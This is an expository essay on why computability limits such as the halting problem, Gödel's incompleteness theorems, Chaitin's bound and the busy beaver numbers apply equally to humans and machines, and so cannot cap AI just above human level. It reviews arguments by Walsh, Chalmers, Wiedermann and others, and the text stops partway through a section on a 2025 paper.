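# Why limits shared by all computers cannot place a ceiling just above humans

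## What a ceiling just above human level would have to be

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. No one knows how far beyond people such a system could get, but some writers think mathematics has already settled part of the question. In the 1930s the logician Kurt Gödel and the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can perform certain tasks. These writers conclude that the same limits must stop artificial intelligence, perhaps not far above the human level.

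The most common form of the argument is that no program can solve the halting problem, the task of telling for any program whether it will eventually finish or run forever, and since an AI is a program, superintelligence has a cap. RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), an article for general readers that drew on the science site Futura, presented Turing's 1936 result as a refutation of the "singularity", the idea that self-improving machines will rapidly outpace us. A reprint, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), links to Futura's original, whose web address includes the words "why AI will never surpass us". The Ukrainian article reaches only the much weaker conclusion that no machine will be all-knowing, and a machine could fall well short of that and still surpass every human.

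Turing's theorem applies to every reasoner that works by computation, which probably includes the human brain. A limit shared by humans and AI implies nothing about the distance between their abilities. Turing gave a version of this answer in 1950, and people keep rediscovering it. When Nathan1123 (2025) asked on the forum LessWrong, in *Implication of Uncomputable Problems*, whether uncomputable problems would hold back even a very powerful AI, the first commenter pointed out that they limit humans too.

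### Some terms from the theory of computation

Turing wanted an exact stand-in for the loose idea of a mechanical procedure, so he described an imaginary device. It has a tape of squares, as long as the work requires, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that fixes the head's next move. This is a Turing machine. It is hopelessly slow, but with enough time and tape it computes anything a modern computer does. Turing also showed that one such machine can do the work of all the others. Write a description of some other machine on its tape, and this universal machine will carry out whatever the other would have done. (That is why a phone can run programs nobody had written when it left the factory.)

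In this theory, a problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given whole number is prime. That problem is decidable because a single procedure always finishes and gives the right answer for every number. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure can do this for all its questions, and the halting problem is the standard example. Undecidability is different from slowness. *Limits of Computing*, a university course page, separates intractable problems, which are too hard to solve on a large scale even with the fastest computers, from impossible ones, which can't be solved even with more speed or time.

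A problem is undecidable when no program can answer every question in an infinite family without ever making a mistake or failing to answer. Single questions in the family can still be easy. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will obviously halt. For any one yes-or-no question, some program gives the correct answer, if only because one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no".

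Gödel's theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a machine could check any proof line by line. If a formal system is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic, and has axioms that a machine could list, then it is incomplete, meaning that there are statements about whole numbers it can neither prove nor refute.

The Church-Turing thesis, as stated in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that an idealised human could compute by following a mechanical procedure, as a clerk might with pencil, paper and instructions. It leaves open whether all human thinking is of that kind. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, in which a universal computing machine (a quantum one, in his account) can perfectly simulate every finite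 physical system. If he is right, such a machine could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith stress that this is an unproven conjecture about physics.

### Absolute and relative limits

*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), mentions the speed of light and Dunbar's number as examples of limits that intelligence may face, but the two are different kinds of limit. The speed of light is an absolute limit, which applies equally to every reasoner in a class, including every thinking machine, and leaves open how far below it any one of them falls. Dunbar's number is an estimate that humans can keep up between 100 and 250 stable relationships, based on a correlation between brain size and group size across primates. It is a relative limit because it depends on the abilities of a particular kind of reasoner, so it should change if the brain changes.

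Undecidability is an absolute limit, and Walsh cites it in his case against runaway growth in machine intelligence: "No amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". In the same paper he predicts machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. The two positions are consistent, since one can accept every theorem he relies on without expecting machines to stall near human level. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that superintelligence does not require solving undecidable problems, and that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty.

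Computability theory is a very poor way to rank machines. A home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited memory and time, could compute exactly the same functions as a modern data centre, yet the data centre is far more useful. A later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), sorts impossibility theorems by mechanism. It places undecidability and incompleteness under deduction, where the theorems rule out perfect certainty. But it describes intractability, the limit on what memory and computing power can reach, as allowing relative comparisons.

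Writers sometimes confuse the two kinds of limit. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, says that constraints from logic and dynamical systems theory "place strict bounds on algorithmic intelligence". That is true of algorithms as a class, but it leaves out where humans stand relative to those bounds. A 2026 Indian Express editorial, *Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, suggests that Gödel's theorems may mark the limit of superintelligence. It then reports that a team in Helsinki had the AI model Claude analyse 16 of Gödel's own workbooks, written in difficult shorthand, and that this took a couple of days where people had struggled for years. If the report is accurate, a machine outperformed people at a task while Gödel's theorems still held.

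### Two tests for a ceiling

The dispute is easier to see with three sets. Let H be the set of questions humans can answer, M the set a machine can answer, and B the set that some proposed bound allows. A "question" may be a single one (is 91 prime?) or a whole task with infinitely many cases (say of any program whether it halts), and a task counts as answered only if every case comes out right. Turing's theorem places the halting task outside B. What a bound of this kind gives us is one line:

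M ⊆ B

M lies inside B, and if brains compute, so does H. But the bound does not determine how much of B either one fills. Suppose B held 1,000 questions. A machine could add at most 10 if humans can answer 990 of them, but might add 990 if humans can answer only 10. The bound and its proof would be the same in both cases.

So a bound is a ceiling just above humans only if it holds for every machine anyone could build, and only if little that matters lies in B but outside H.

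Real limits often fail the first test because they apply to only one way of building machines. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers engineers who reach human-level AI by simulating a human brain. Past a certain point, improving the simulation makes it more faithful to the brain but no more intelligent, so the method cannot go much beyond our level. Chalmers thinks that machine learning and artificial evolution do not share this defect. If he is right, this ceiling applies to brain emulation but not to machines in general.

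Landgrebe and Smith also defend a limit on all machines, but a different kind of limit. They argue that human intelligence is the product of a complex system that nobody can model adequately, so artificial general intelligence is impossible. They explicitly do not claim that such a system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. On their view, M never includes all of H, and machines fall short of people in the abilities that matter most. Someone who puts the ceiling just above humans must instead think that machines can match us and then stop. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that accepting human-level general AI while calling superintelligence impossible means supposing that human general intelligence is roughly the upper bound for machines.

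The second test depends on what "matters", which is a judgement that can't be settled by a theorem. There will always be something in B outside H, such as the product of two million-digit numbers that nobody has had a reason to multiply. If everything in B outside H were like that, the ceiling would be real for practical purposes. A handful of cures or working designs there would be enough to disprove it.

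### Where such a ceiling exists

Some single tasks do have ceilings of this kind. In noughts and crosses, two players take turns to fill a grid of nine squares, and the first to get three in a row wins. The grid can be filled in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. The game is a draw if both sides play correctly, and an attentive adult soon learns never to lose, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that adult. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses the game as a miniature world in which the goal is to win or, failing that, not to lose, and observes that no behaviour in such a world could be more intelligent than the best strategy.

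Both tests come out positive. The bound follows from the rules of the game, so it holds for every possible machine, and the adult already stands at it. The headroom, meaning the distance on a given task between the best human performance and the best possible performance, is zero. (Against a careless opponent there may be a little left, because a clever player can steer towards positions where people tend to blunder.)

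Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, so it has a maximum that no player can exceed. But the search is far too large to carry out, and the same paper concludes that players can get ever closer to the maximum but never reach it in practice. Knowing that a maximum exists is therefore not enough to tell how close people come to it. We also need a separate fact about people, which we have for noughts and crosses.

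The choice of scale can also make scores appear to approach a meaningful ceiling when there isn't one. Suppose a perfect chess player scores 1 and three programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The programs seem to be approaching a ceiling, but if each score I is converted to 1/(1 − I), they score 10, 100 and 1,000. The 2012 paper discusses this transformation but describes the original scale as more plausible for chess. Chalmers and Walsh raise the same difficulty with logarithmic scales. A flattening curve of scores is weak evidence of a ceiling unless we know what additional abilities the last few points represent.

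*Can Intelligence Explode?* tries to extend the reasoning from games to intelligence as a whole. It uses a formal measure that gives every agent a score between zero and one, which is the agent's expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler environments given more weight. A theoretical agent named AIXI has the highest score, and no computer can run it. Intelligence on this measure has an upper bound, which applies to every machine by definition. The paper considers the possibility that humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, and its author writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." He also finds no good argument for placing humans near the top. That degree of confidence seems right, since nobody has worked out the human score on this measure.

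### Whose level is human level

"Human level" may mean the level of one unaided person, the best expert in a field, or a whole civilisation with its libraries, laboratories and computers. H grows from each meaning to the next, so the part of B outside H shrinks. An unaided person cannot usefully forecast next week's weather, but a civilisation with satellites and supercomputers does so every day. A machine that did the same would be far above human level in the first sense and equal to it in the last.

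Authors choose different baselines for human intelligence. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Walsh complains that people who talk of passing human intelligence seldom say whether they mean the average human or the smartest ever, and he suggests thinking of a probability distribution instead of a point. For games, *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines an average strategy as the one that earns the average payoff in a tournament of human players, with a format agreed on by experts, but acknowledges that even this definition is partly subjective.

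Under the civilisation baseline, if H includes whatever people can do with their machines, and every AI counts as one of those machines, then no AI can ever exceed H. This passes the second test, but only because of how H is defined. Chalmers avoids the problem by fixing the baseline at current human standards and counting people with implants or other technological extensions of the mind as artificial.

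A similar trick at the other end uses the idealised clerk of the Church-Turing thesis. Yampolskiy reads the thesis as making human-level intelligence equivalent to a universal Turing machine, assuming the human has infinite computational resources. In that sense people are already at the limit of what is computable, and no ordinary computer can go further. But with endless paper and time, the clerk could work through a superintelligence's program by hand without understanding any of it. Real people get tired and die after some decades, and none of the three ordinary meanings of human level comes close to what the clerk can do.

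### Chalmers on limits in intelligence space

Chalmers lists a ceiling among the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion, the process in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. His argument goes from human-level AI to AI above human level (AI+), and from there to AI far above it (AI++). An opponent can reject this argument by claiming that humans lie at a limit point in the space of possible intelligences. We may be as intelligent as a system could be, or we may be at a local peak, from which no easy path leads to anything higher.

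He found neither suggestion very plausible. He granted that physics and the principles of computation may well limit intelligence, but he saw little reason to think that human cognition is close to those limits, and he thought it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper bound so recently. He answered the local peak suggestion by arguing that the space has an enormous number of dimensions, and so of paths, and that designers, unlike a process of small steps, can leap to a distant promising region. He worried more about diminishing returns, where each gain in intelligence yields a smaller gain in the next generation.

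Chalmers's argument is one from coincidence, and he did not offer it as a proof. Walsh, writing six years later, agreed that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is at or close to a limit, but added that there is equally little reason to think the limits lie far above us. But if we know nothing about where a limit lies, the region just above humans is only a small part of the range where it could be, which favours Chalmers. His argument applies only to limits that have nothing to do with humans, such as the speed of light or the halting problem. A machine that learned everything it knew from human writing might stop near human level for that reason rather than by coincidence.

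## What undecidability and incompleteness prove, and about whom

The halting problem has nothing to do with humans. We can check this because the proofs are short, and if human ability helped set such limits, it would have to appear among the assumptions.

### The halting proof

Suppose someone claims to have written a program, H, that solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H would always finish and correctly answer "halts" if p eventually stops when run on x, or "runs forever" if it doesn't.

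Anyone who owned H could use it as a part of another program, D. D takes the text of a program p and follows three steps:

1. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is "halts", loop forever.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

(There is nothing strange about giving a program its own text. A word counter can count the words in the file that holds its own code.)

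When D is given its own text as input, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Both of H's possible outputs are wrong, so no such program can exist.

The argument assumes nothing about how H works. H could be a neural network with a trillion parameters, or a program that took a civilisation ten thousand years to write, and it would still fail on D. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, a proof that uses a given reasoner to construct a question which that reasoner must answer wrongly or not at all.

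### One procedure, infinitely many cases

Only H has trouble determining whether D halts. Suppose H is a real program that tries to predict halting and sometimes gets stuck. If H gets stuck on D, then D waits forever at its first step and never halts, so anyone who can see that H is stuck knows the answer. We could even add a line to H that gives the right answer for D. The improved program has its own D, on which it fails, but it answers correctly for the original D.

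So every program fails on some question, but the question may differ from program to program. No single yes-or-no question defeats them all, because either the program that always answers yes or the one that always answers no gets it right. For any finite set of questions, some program also answers every one correctly, because a program can contain a table of answers. For example, a table exists that correctly lists which programs under a million characters halt on an empty input. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out such a table, though it doesn't show how to fill it in.

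Printing the right answer by luck isn't knowledge. If a program halts, a machine can find that out by running it and waiting. But when a program runs forever, no amount of waiting will confirm that it never stops. To know that, a reasoner needs a proof, and what it can prove depends on which axioms it starts from.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system T meets the conditions for incompleteness if it is consistent, has listable axioms and includes some basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Gödel's first theorem, from 1931, assumed slightly more than consistency, and the logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. The second theorem, which needs slightly more arithmetic, states that T cannot prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence that expresses T's own consistency.

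A system that fails any one of these conditions can be complete. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is consistent and has axioms that a program can list, yet it proves or disproves every statement in its language. If we take all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms, the system is consistent and complete, but no program can list those axioms. If we take every statement as an axiom, true or false, a program can list them, but the system proves everything, including contradictions.

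Incompleteness follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem. Suppose everything T proves about halting is true. If T could also settle whether any program p halts on any input x, a program could solve the halting problem by listing T's theorems until either "p halts on x" or "p never halts on x" appeared. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, so for some p and x, T proves neither statement. In that case p never halts on x, because if it did, T could prove it by writing out the run step by step.

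Gödel's own proof, like Turing's, relies on self-reference. He assigned code numbers to formulas and proofs, which turned statements about what T can prove into statements about whole numbers. He used these codes to construct a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. That would contradict G, making T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which means G is true.

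The reasoning in that last paragraph is itself elementary arithmetic about codes, and T can carry it out. T therefore proves this:

Con(T) → G

The second theorem follows at once, because if T could prove Con(T), it could also prove G. But the same line shows how little it takes to get past the obstacle. Add "T is consistent" to T as a new axiom, and the larger system proves G in one more step. A machine can use the larger system as easily as the old one. (The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can recognise truths like G in a way that no machine can.)

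Adding Con(T) to a system T as a new axiom can create a contradiction even if T is consistent. For example, we can add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. If PA is consistent, then by the second theorem the new system is too. But the new system proves its own inconsistency, so adding the claim that it is consistent produces a contradiction. Before adding Con(T), people and machines alike therefore need some reason to trust T that doesn't come from T, such as thinking that its axioms are true.

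The theorems are about T. To apply them to a machine, we have to consider the list of arithmetical sentences that the machine would ever put forward as proved. If that list is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it leaves some truths out. A language model that contradicts itself falls outside Gödel's theorem, though its list still can't contain all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else. The mathematics that describes a machine doesn't limit what the machine can assert, just as the equations that describe a radio don't limit what a broadcaster can say over it. So the theorems don't cover large language models merely because such models rest on formal systems such as probability and statistics, as The Indian Express suggested.

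### Chains of stronger theories

The enlarged system, T₁, also meets Gödel's conditions, so it has an unprovable sentence of its own, and we can add Con(T₁) to get T₂, and so on. After infinitely many steps, we can combine all these systems into one and continue from there. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) traces the idea of such sequences to a 1939 paper by Turing. Turing showed that every true statement of the form "program p never halts" becomes provable at some point in a sequence of this kind.

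In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman went further by adding something stronger than consistency at each step. For every formula φ about whole numbers, his chain adds this axiom:

For every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

In effect, the new system adds the assumption that whatever the old one proves is true. Feferman proved that if we repeat this step far enough into the infinite, every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage.

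This apparent way around Gödel depends on a trick. To get past the first infinite stage, someone has to supply a program that lists all the systems so far, and many different programs produce the same list. Suppose we want to prove that p never halts. We can write a program that lists T, T₁, T₂ and so on, but that also adds, if p ever halts, a system containing the claim that the entire pool of listed systems is consistent. If p never halts, we get the ordinary list. If p did halt, the pool would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. The next step up the chain adds the axiom that the pool is consistent, which implies that p never halts.

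The proof is valid, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether p halts. The listing program was a legitimate choice only because p never halts, so whoever chose it had to know that already or guess correctly. *Feferman's completeness theorem* points out that Turing's and Feferman's proofs both use this trick by relying on non-standard definitions of the axioms.

If a program could choose the right list at every stage, all the systems together would form one consistent and complete system with listable axioms, which Gödel's first theorem forbids. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that some routes up Feferman's chain reach every arithmetical truth, but that none of these routes can be defined by a Σ¹₁ formula, even though such formulas can define the set of halting programs and much else that no computer can calculate. The paper adds that Feferman stressed how little the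 result helps us to know. A machine can keep climbing the ordinary steps and prove new theorems at each one, but no program can lead it to every arithmetical truth.

### Chaitin's version

One form of incompleteness involves a number, which makes it the most tempting place to look for a ceiling. The algorithmic information in a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very little, because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have about a million bits, because usually no program much shorter than the full list can print them. We can measure a formal system the same way, by the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems.

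In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that a consistent system of complexity n cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above about n. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) gives the exact conditions, which are close to Gödel's. The system must be consistent and contain a small amount of arithmetic, and a program must be able to list its theorems.

The proof is a search. Write K(T) for the complexity of T, and choose a number L. Now write a program that goes through T's theorems until it finds one stating that some string has complexity above L, and then prints that string. The program needs K(T) bits to list the theorems, about log₂ L bits to store L, and a fixed number c of bits for the search itself. Because a logarithm grows so slowly, once L is a little larger than K(T) + c we have:

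K(T) + log₂ L + c < L

If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than L bits would print a string that T had proved to need more than L bits. T could also prove that the program prints this string, by writing out the run step by step, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore never proves that a specific string needs more than L bits.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, on which mathematicians base almost all their work. Suppose ZFC had a complexity of 5,000 bits. The great majority of 6,000-bit strings would be more complex than that, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) calls this an especially strong kind of incompleteness, because the statements form a very simple infinite family and a system can prove only finitely many of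 them.

But we can be confident of such statements without a proof. There are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ strings of 6,000 bits and fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 5,000 bits, so anyone who tosses a coin 6,000 times and declares that the result has complexity above 5,000 has less than one chance in 2⁹⁹⁹ of being wrong. A machine can do this as well as a person can. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) makes a similar point using a rough estimate of the real bound, at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of formal system and programming language.

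Chaitin's number does not cap how much a system can discover. Ordinary arithmetic proves "k = k" for every whole number k, including numbers with a billion random digits, and such a theorem contains far more information than the axioms do. This disproves, as stated, a looser principle Chaitin suggested, that axioms of complexity n cannot yield theorems much more complex than n. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) explains that only a much weaker version follows from Chaitin's theorem: nobody can prove a result from the axioms and also prove from them that it is substantially more complex than they are.

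The bound isn't a stable measure of a formal system either. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's objection that the bound depends heavily on the programming language used to measure complexity. For any given system, one can choose a language that makes the bound zero without changing what the system proves.

### What is fixed and what moves

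The halting problem is undecidable, so no program on an ordinary computer will ever solve it, whatever axioms mathematicians adopt and however fast the hardware becomes. With incompleteness, which sentences are unprovable depends on the axioms, because "unprovable" always means unprovable in some system T. A reasoner who accepts a stronger system can prove sentences that T could not, but the stronger system has unprovable sentences of its own.

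None of the proofs includes a measure of human ability. They involve a program H, a formal system T and, in Chaitin's case, a length in bits. The proofs would be the same if every mathematician in history had been twice as able, or half as able. We therefore can't use the theorems to work out how much of what is provable people have already proved. For that we need a problem where we can compare what people have proved with what the axioms allow, and one such problem exists.

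### The busy beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó looked for a very simple example of something that no program can compute. A Turing machine's state is in effect one row of its rule table. When started on a blank tape, some machines with two symbols and n states run forever, and others stop. The busy beaver number, BB(n), is the number of steps in the longest run among those that stop.

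If we knew BB(n), we could tell which n-state machines halt by running each one for that many steps, since any machine still running after that will never stop. So no program can compute BB(n) for every n. An overestimate would work too, so no computable function can stay above BB(n) for every n. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) states that the busy beaver numbers eventually outgrow every computable sequence. (The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann has used this growth in an argument against superintelligence.) Yet each value of BB(n) is a single whole number, which some program can print.

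The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó wrote of the four-state case that "the situation seems to be entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the best candidate in 1989, a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps.

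In 2024 an online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic post, proved that no five-state machine beats the Busy Beaver record. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how. After removing duplicates, the contributors had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. No single program could do this for all of them, so the contributors wrote many, each of which recognises some pattern of behaviour that can never lead to a stop. Thirteen machines could not be settled by any of these programs and needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating loop. The collaboration wrote the whole argument in Coq, a program that checks proofs line by line.

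The halting problem remains undecidable after this proof. The contributors answered a finite set of questions, which the undecidability theorem had always allowed.

### Six states and beyond

Six states are much harder. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the best lower bound as follows, from a machine that a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025:

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, or a one followed by ten billion zeros. We read the bound from the right, starting with a tower a little over eight tens high. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine (2025) noted that even the much smaller bound from 2022 had more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

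By 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines were undecided, counting equivalent ones once. The best known is Antihydra, which Dos Santos and colleagues reduce to a few lines of arithmetic. It keeps two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4. If b is even, with b = 2k, it adds 2 to a and replaces b with 3k + 2. If b is odd, with b = 2k + 1, it stops if a is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 from a and replaces b with 3k + 3. The pairs begin (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36). Antihydra stops only if, at some point, b has been odd more than twice as often as even. If odd and even behave like coin tosses, this is extremely unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens.

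Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used the AI model Gemini to find and prove exact rules of this sort for eleven more six-state machines. It is still not known whether those machines halt. They also write that the busy beaver problem will always contain "problems beyond the reach of any given algorithm", however sophisticated AI becomes. This is right, but "any given" means only that each algorithm has some problem it can't solve, and another algorithm may solve that problem.

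### Where the standard axioms give out

We also know a point past which ZFC certainly can't determine BB(n). We can build a Turing machine, with some number of states n, that works through every possible proof in ZFC and stops only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever. If ZFC could prove the true value of BB(n), it could also prove that the machine is still running after that many steps and therefore never stops. That would amount to proving ZFC's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. In a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the logician Harvey Friedman explained that "unprovable" here means that, from this size upwards, ZFC cannot prove BB(n) = m for any number m.

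Finding a smaller Turing machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle shows that ZFC's limits begin with simpler machines. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the latest record as 215 states, which Vladimir Reshetnikov reached on 21 October 2026 with a computer-checked proof that he formalised using the AI model Claude. The record was 432 until earlier that month, and people working with AI models also set two of the records in between.

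This limit also depends on the axioms. A reasoner who adds "ZFC is consistent" to them can immediately prove that the 215-state machine never stops. *Logical independence* also lists a 493-state machine whose halting remains unsettled in a much stronger system, which has added axioms about extremely large infinite sets.

People have proved the Busy Beaver values for machines with up to five states, and the smallest number of states at which ZFC is known to be unable to prove the value is 215. Some of the machines in between would matter a great deal. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who worked out which 25-state machines halt would therefore settle the conjecture.

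The gap may be much narrower than it looks, because 215 is only the smallest example anyone has built so far. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC fails to determine BB(20). After the new six-state bound came out, he wrote in a comment on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he "ought to adjust downwards" his estimate of where this kind of failure begins. No one has ruled out that it begins at six.

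The gap shows that the theorems allow more to be proved than people have proved so far, but not that any machine can prove it. The values outgrow every computable function, so no computable rule for how long to run the machines allows enough time for every n. Each new value requires new arguments about machines that nobody can simply run to the end, and even where a proof from ZFC exists, it may be too long for anything in the universe to write down.

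A superintelligence might solve the Busy Beaver problem for six states but never for seven, which would put it only one state ahead of us. One more state can be an enormous step, as the jump from 47,176,870 for five states to the lower bound for six shows. The superintelligence could also still be far better than people at every problem where the answers don't grow this fast.

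## Formal arguments that rank machines against humans

Some papers use computability theory to rank machines above or below people. The theorems themselves aren't about people, so such a ranking needs an extra definition, premise or conjecture that is. In each paper, we can look for the step that introduces humans and check whether the argument still works with person and machine swapped.

### Humans on a scale of unsolvable problems

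In a 2012 journal article, Jiří Wiedermann argued against superintelligence by trying to locate human intelligence on a scale of unsolvable problems. He assumed that all thinking, in people and machines, is a kind of computation. He also counted people together with the instruments they use, so an astronomer and the Hubble telescope form a single "cognitive system".

Wiedermann thought an ordinary Turing machine was a poor model of such a system because it receives its whole input at the start and begins each new job with a blank tape. People receive information bit by bit, respond to it and remember what happened. He therefore used an interactive Turing machine, which reads an endless stream of symbols, writes another, and keeps its memory throughout. He also allowed it "advice", a string of symbols from outside that may depend on how many symbols the machine has read so far, but not on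 which ones. The advice represents changes that follow no algorithm, such as those caused by evolution.

Advice can contain information that no program could compute, so it can let the machines solve problems that ordinary computers cannot. Suppose that for each size n, the advice names the program that runs longest among all programs of that size that eventually stop. The machine can run this program to the end and count the steps, which gives it a time limit that works like a busy beaver number. Any program of size n that runs past this limit will never stop, so with the right advice for every n, the machine solves the halting problem. Wiedermann also cited a proof that longer and longer advice lets the machines solve more and more problems, so this model has infinitely many levels of intelligence above the human one.

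He admitted that nobody knows how to get such advice. The proof shows only that the right strings exist. The levels are also useless for ranking actual minds, because they differ only in how machines behave over an endless stream. A person takes in a finite amount of information in a lifetime, and an ordinary program with a large enough table could give all the same responses, so nothing a person did could show that they had used uncomputable advice.

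To place humans more exactly, Wiedermann turned to the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the form of their questions. The level called Σ₁ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that P(x)?", where a program can check P for any particular x. The halting problem belongs here, because it asks whether there is a step at which the program stops. The next level, Σ₂, contains questions of this form:

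Is there an x such that, for every y, P(x, y)?

For example, we might ask whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs. This is true exactly when there is a number x such that, for every input larger than x and every number of steps, the program is still running after that many steps. Even a machine that could look up the answer to any halting question couldn't settle every question of this kind.

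Wiedermann's thesis is that the power of human-level intelligence goes no higher than Σ₂, but he didn't claim that people can solve every problem on that level. To support the thesis, he cited Penrose, who had suggested that the human mind might be able to decide Σ₂ questions, and several logicians and philosophers who had reached similar conclusions. He also cited the red-green Turing machine, a model he had developed with the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen.

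A red-green machine is a Turing machine that never halts and whose states are each either red or green. Its answer is "yes" if it eventually stays green forever. To apply it to the halting problem, we colour all of a program's states red except the one in which it would halt, which we colour green and have the machine remain in. The machine turns green if the program halts and stays red if it doesn't. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen showed that such machines recognise exactly the problems in Σ₂. Wiedermann saw the colour changes as a picture of how people waver between yes and no on a hard question.

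But a laptop with enough memory could run a red-green machine, because the machine's rule table is ordinary. The additional power comes entirely from how we agree to read the answer. Someone who sees the machine red on Tuesday can't tell whether it will turn green on Wednesday. If people reach Σ₂ by changing their minds without ever having to announce a final answer, a laptop reaches it the same way.

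### Beyond humans "in principle"

Wiedermann thought it conceivable that machines would reach human intelligence, but he expected no substantial progress towards the higher levels of the hierarchy, mainly because of the busy beaver numbers. He considered whether faster computers could solve Σ₂ problems by brute force, running each computation in the hope that it stops, and answered that no computable growth in computing power can keep up with these numbers. His example, based on a lower bound that M. W. Green proved in 1964, was that some ten-state machine runs for more steps than a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes before it stops. The current record for six states is already far larger.

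He was right that brute force can't succeed, but it fails for people as well. He turns this shared failure into an argument against superintelligence by defining superintelligence as the ability to solve problems that the human mind can't solve even in principle. But in principle a person can do whatever the idealised clerk of the Church-Turing thesis can, so under this definition nothing an ordinary computer does could count as superintelligent. A machine that proved in an afternoon what would take every living mathematician a million years would still be at the human level.

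Wiedermann accepted that machines could surpass humans in this other sense. He wrote that future systems would solve problems that the human mind can solve in principle "substantially faster and more reliably than humans". A large and general enough advantage of this kind would be superintelligence in the usual sense.

He proposed that mathematicians search through known results, adapt some of them and combine them into new proofs. The search can take generations. Once all the necessary results are available, several people may find the same proof at about the same time. On this account, a machine that searched faster or knew more results would find proofs sooner than people do, without any uncomputable advice.

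Wiedermann mentioned that some form of hypercomputation, the hypothetical computation of functions that no Turing machine can compute, might offer a way past the shared limit. Some physicists have described spacetimes around black holes in which an observer could receive the result of an endless computation after a finite time. Wiedermann thought any progress here would depend on physics.

### Accuracy, trust and a program that does the opposite

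A more recent proof involves humans directly. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The result depends heavily on how the paper defines these three properties.

The system receives a question and either answers it or outputs "don't know". It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, even if it often outputs "don't know". People trust the system if they assume it is accurate, whether because of a proof, a long series of tests, or a mistake. The system is a human-level reasoner if it can solve every case that a human can solve with a proof. If the system uses chance, it counts as able to solve a case if its probability of success is above zero.

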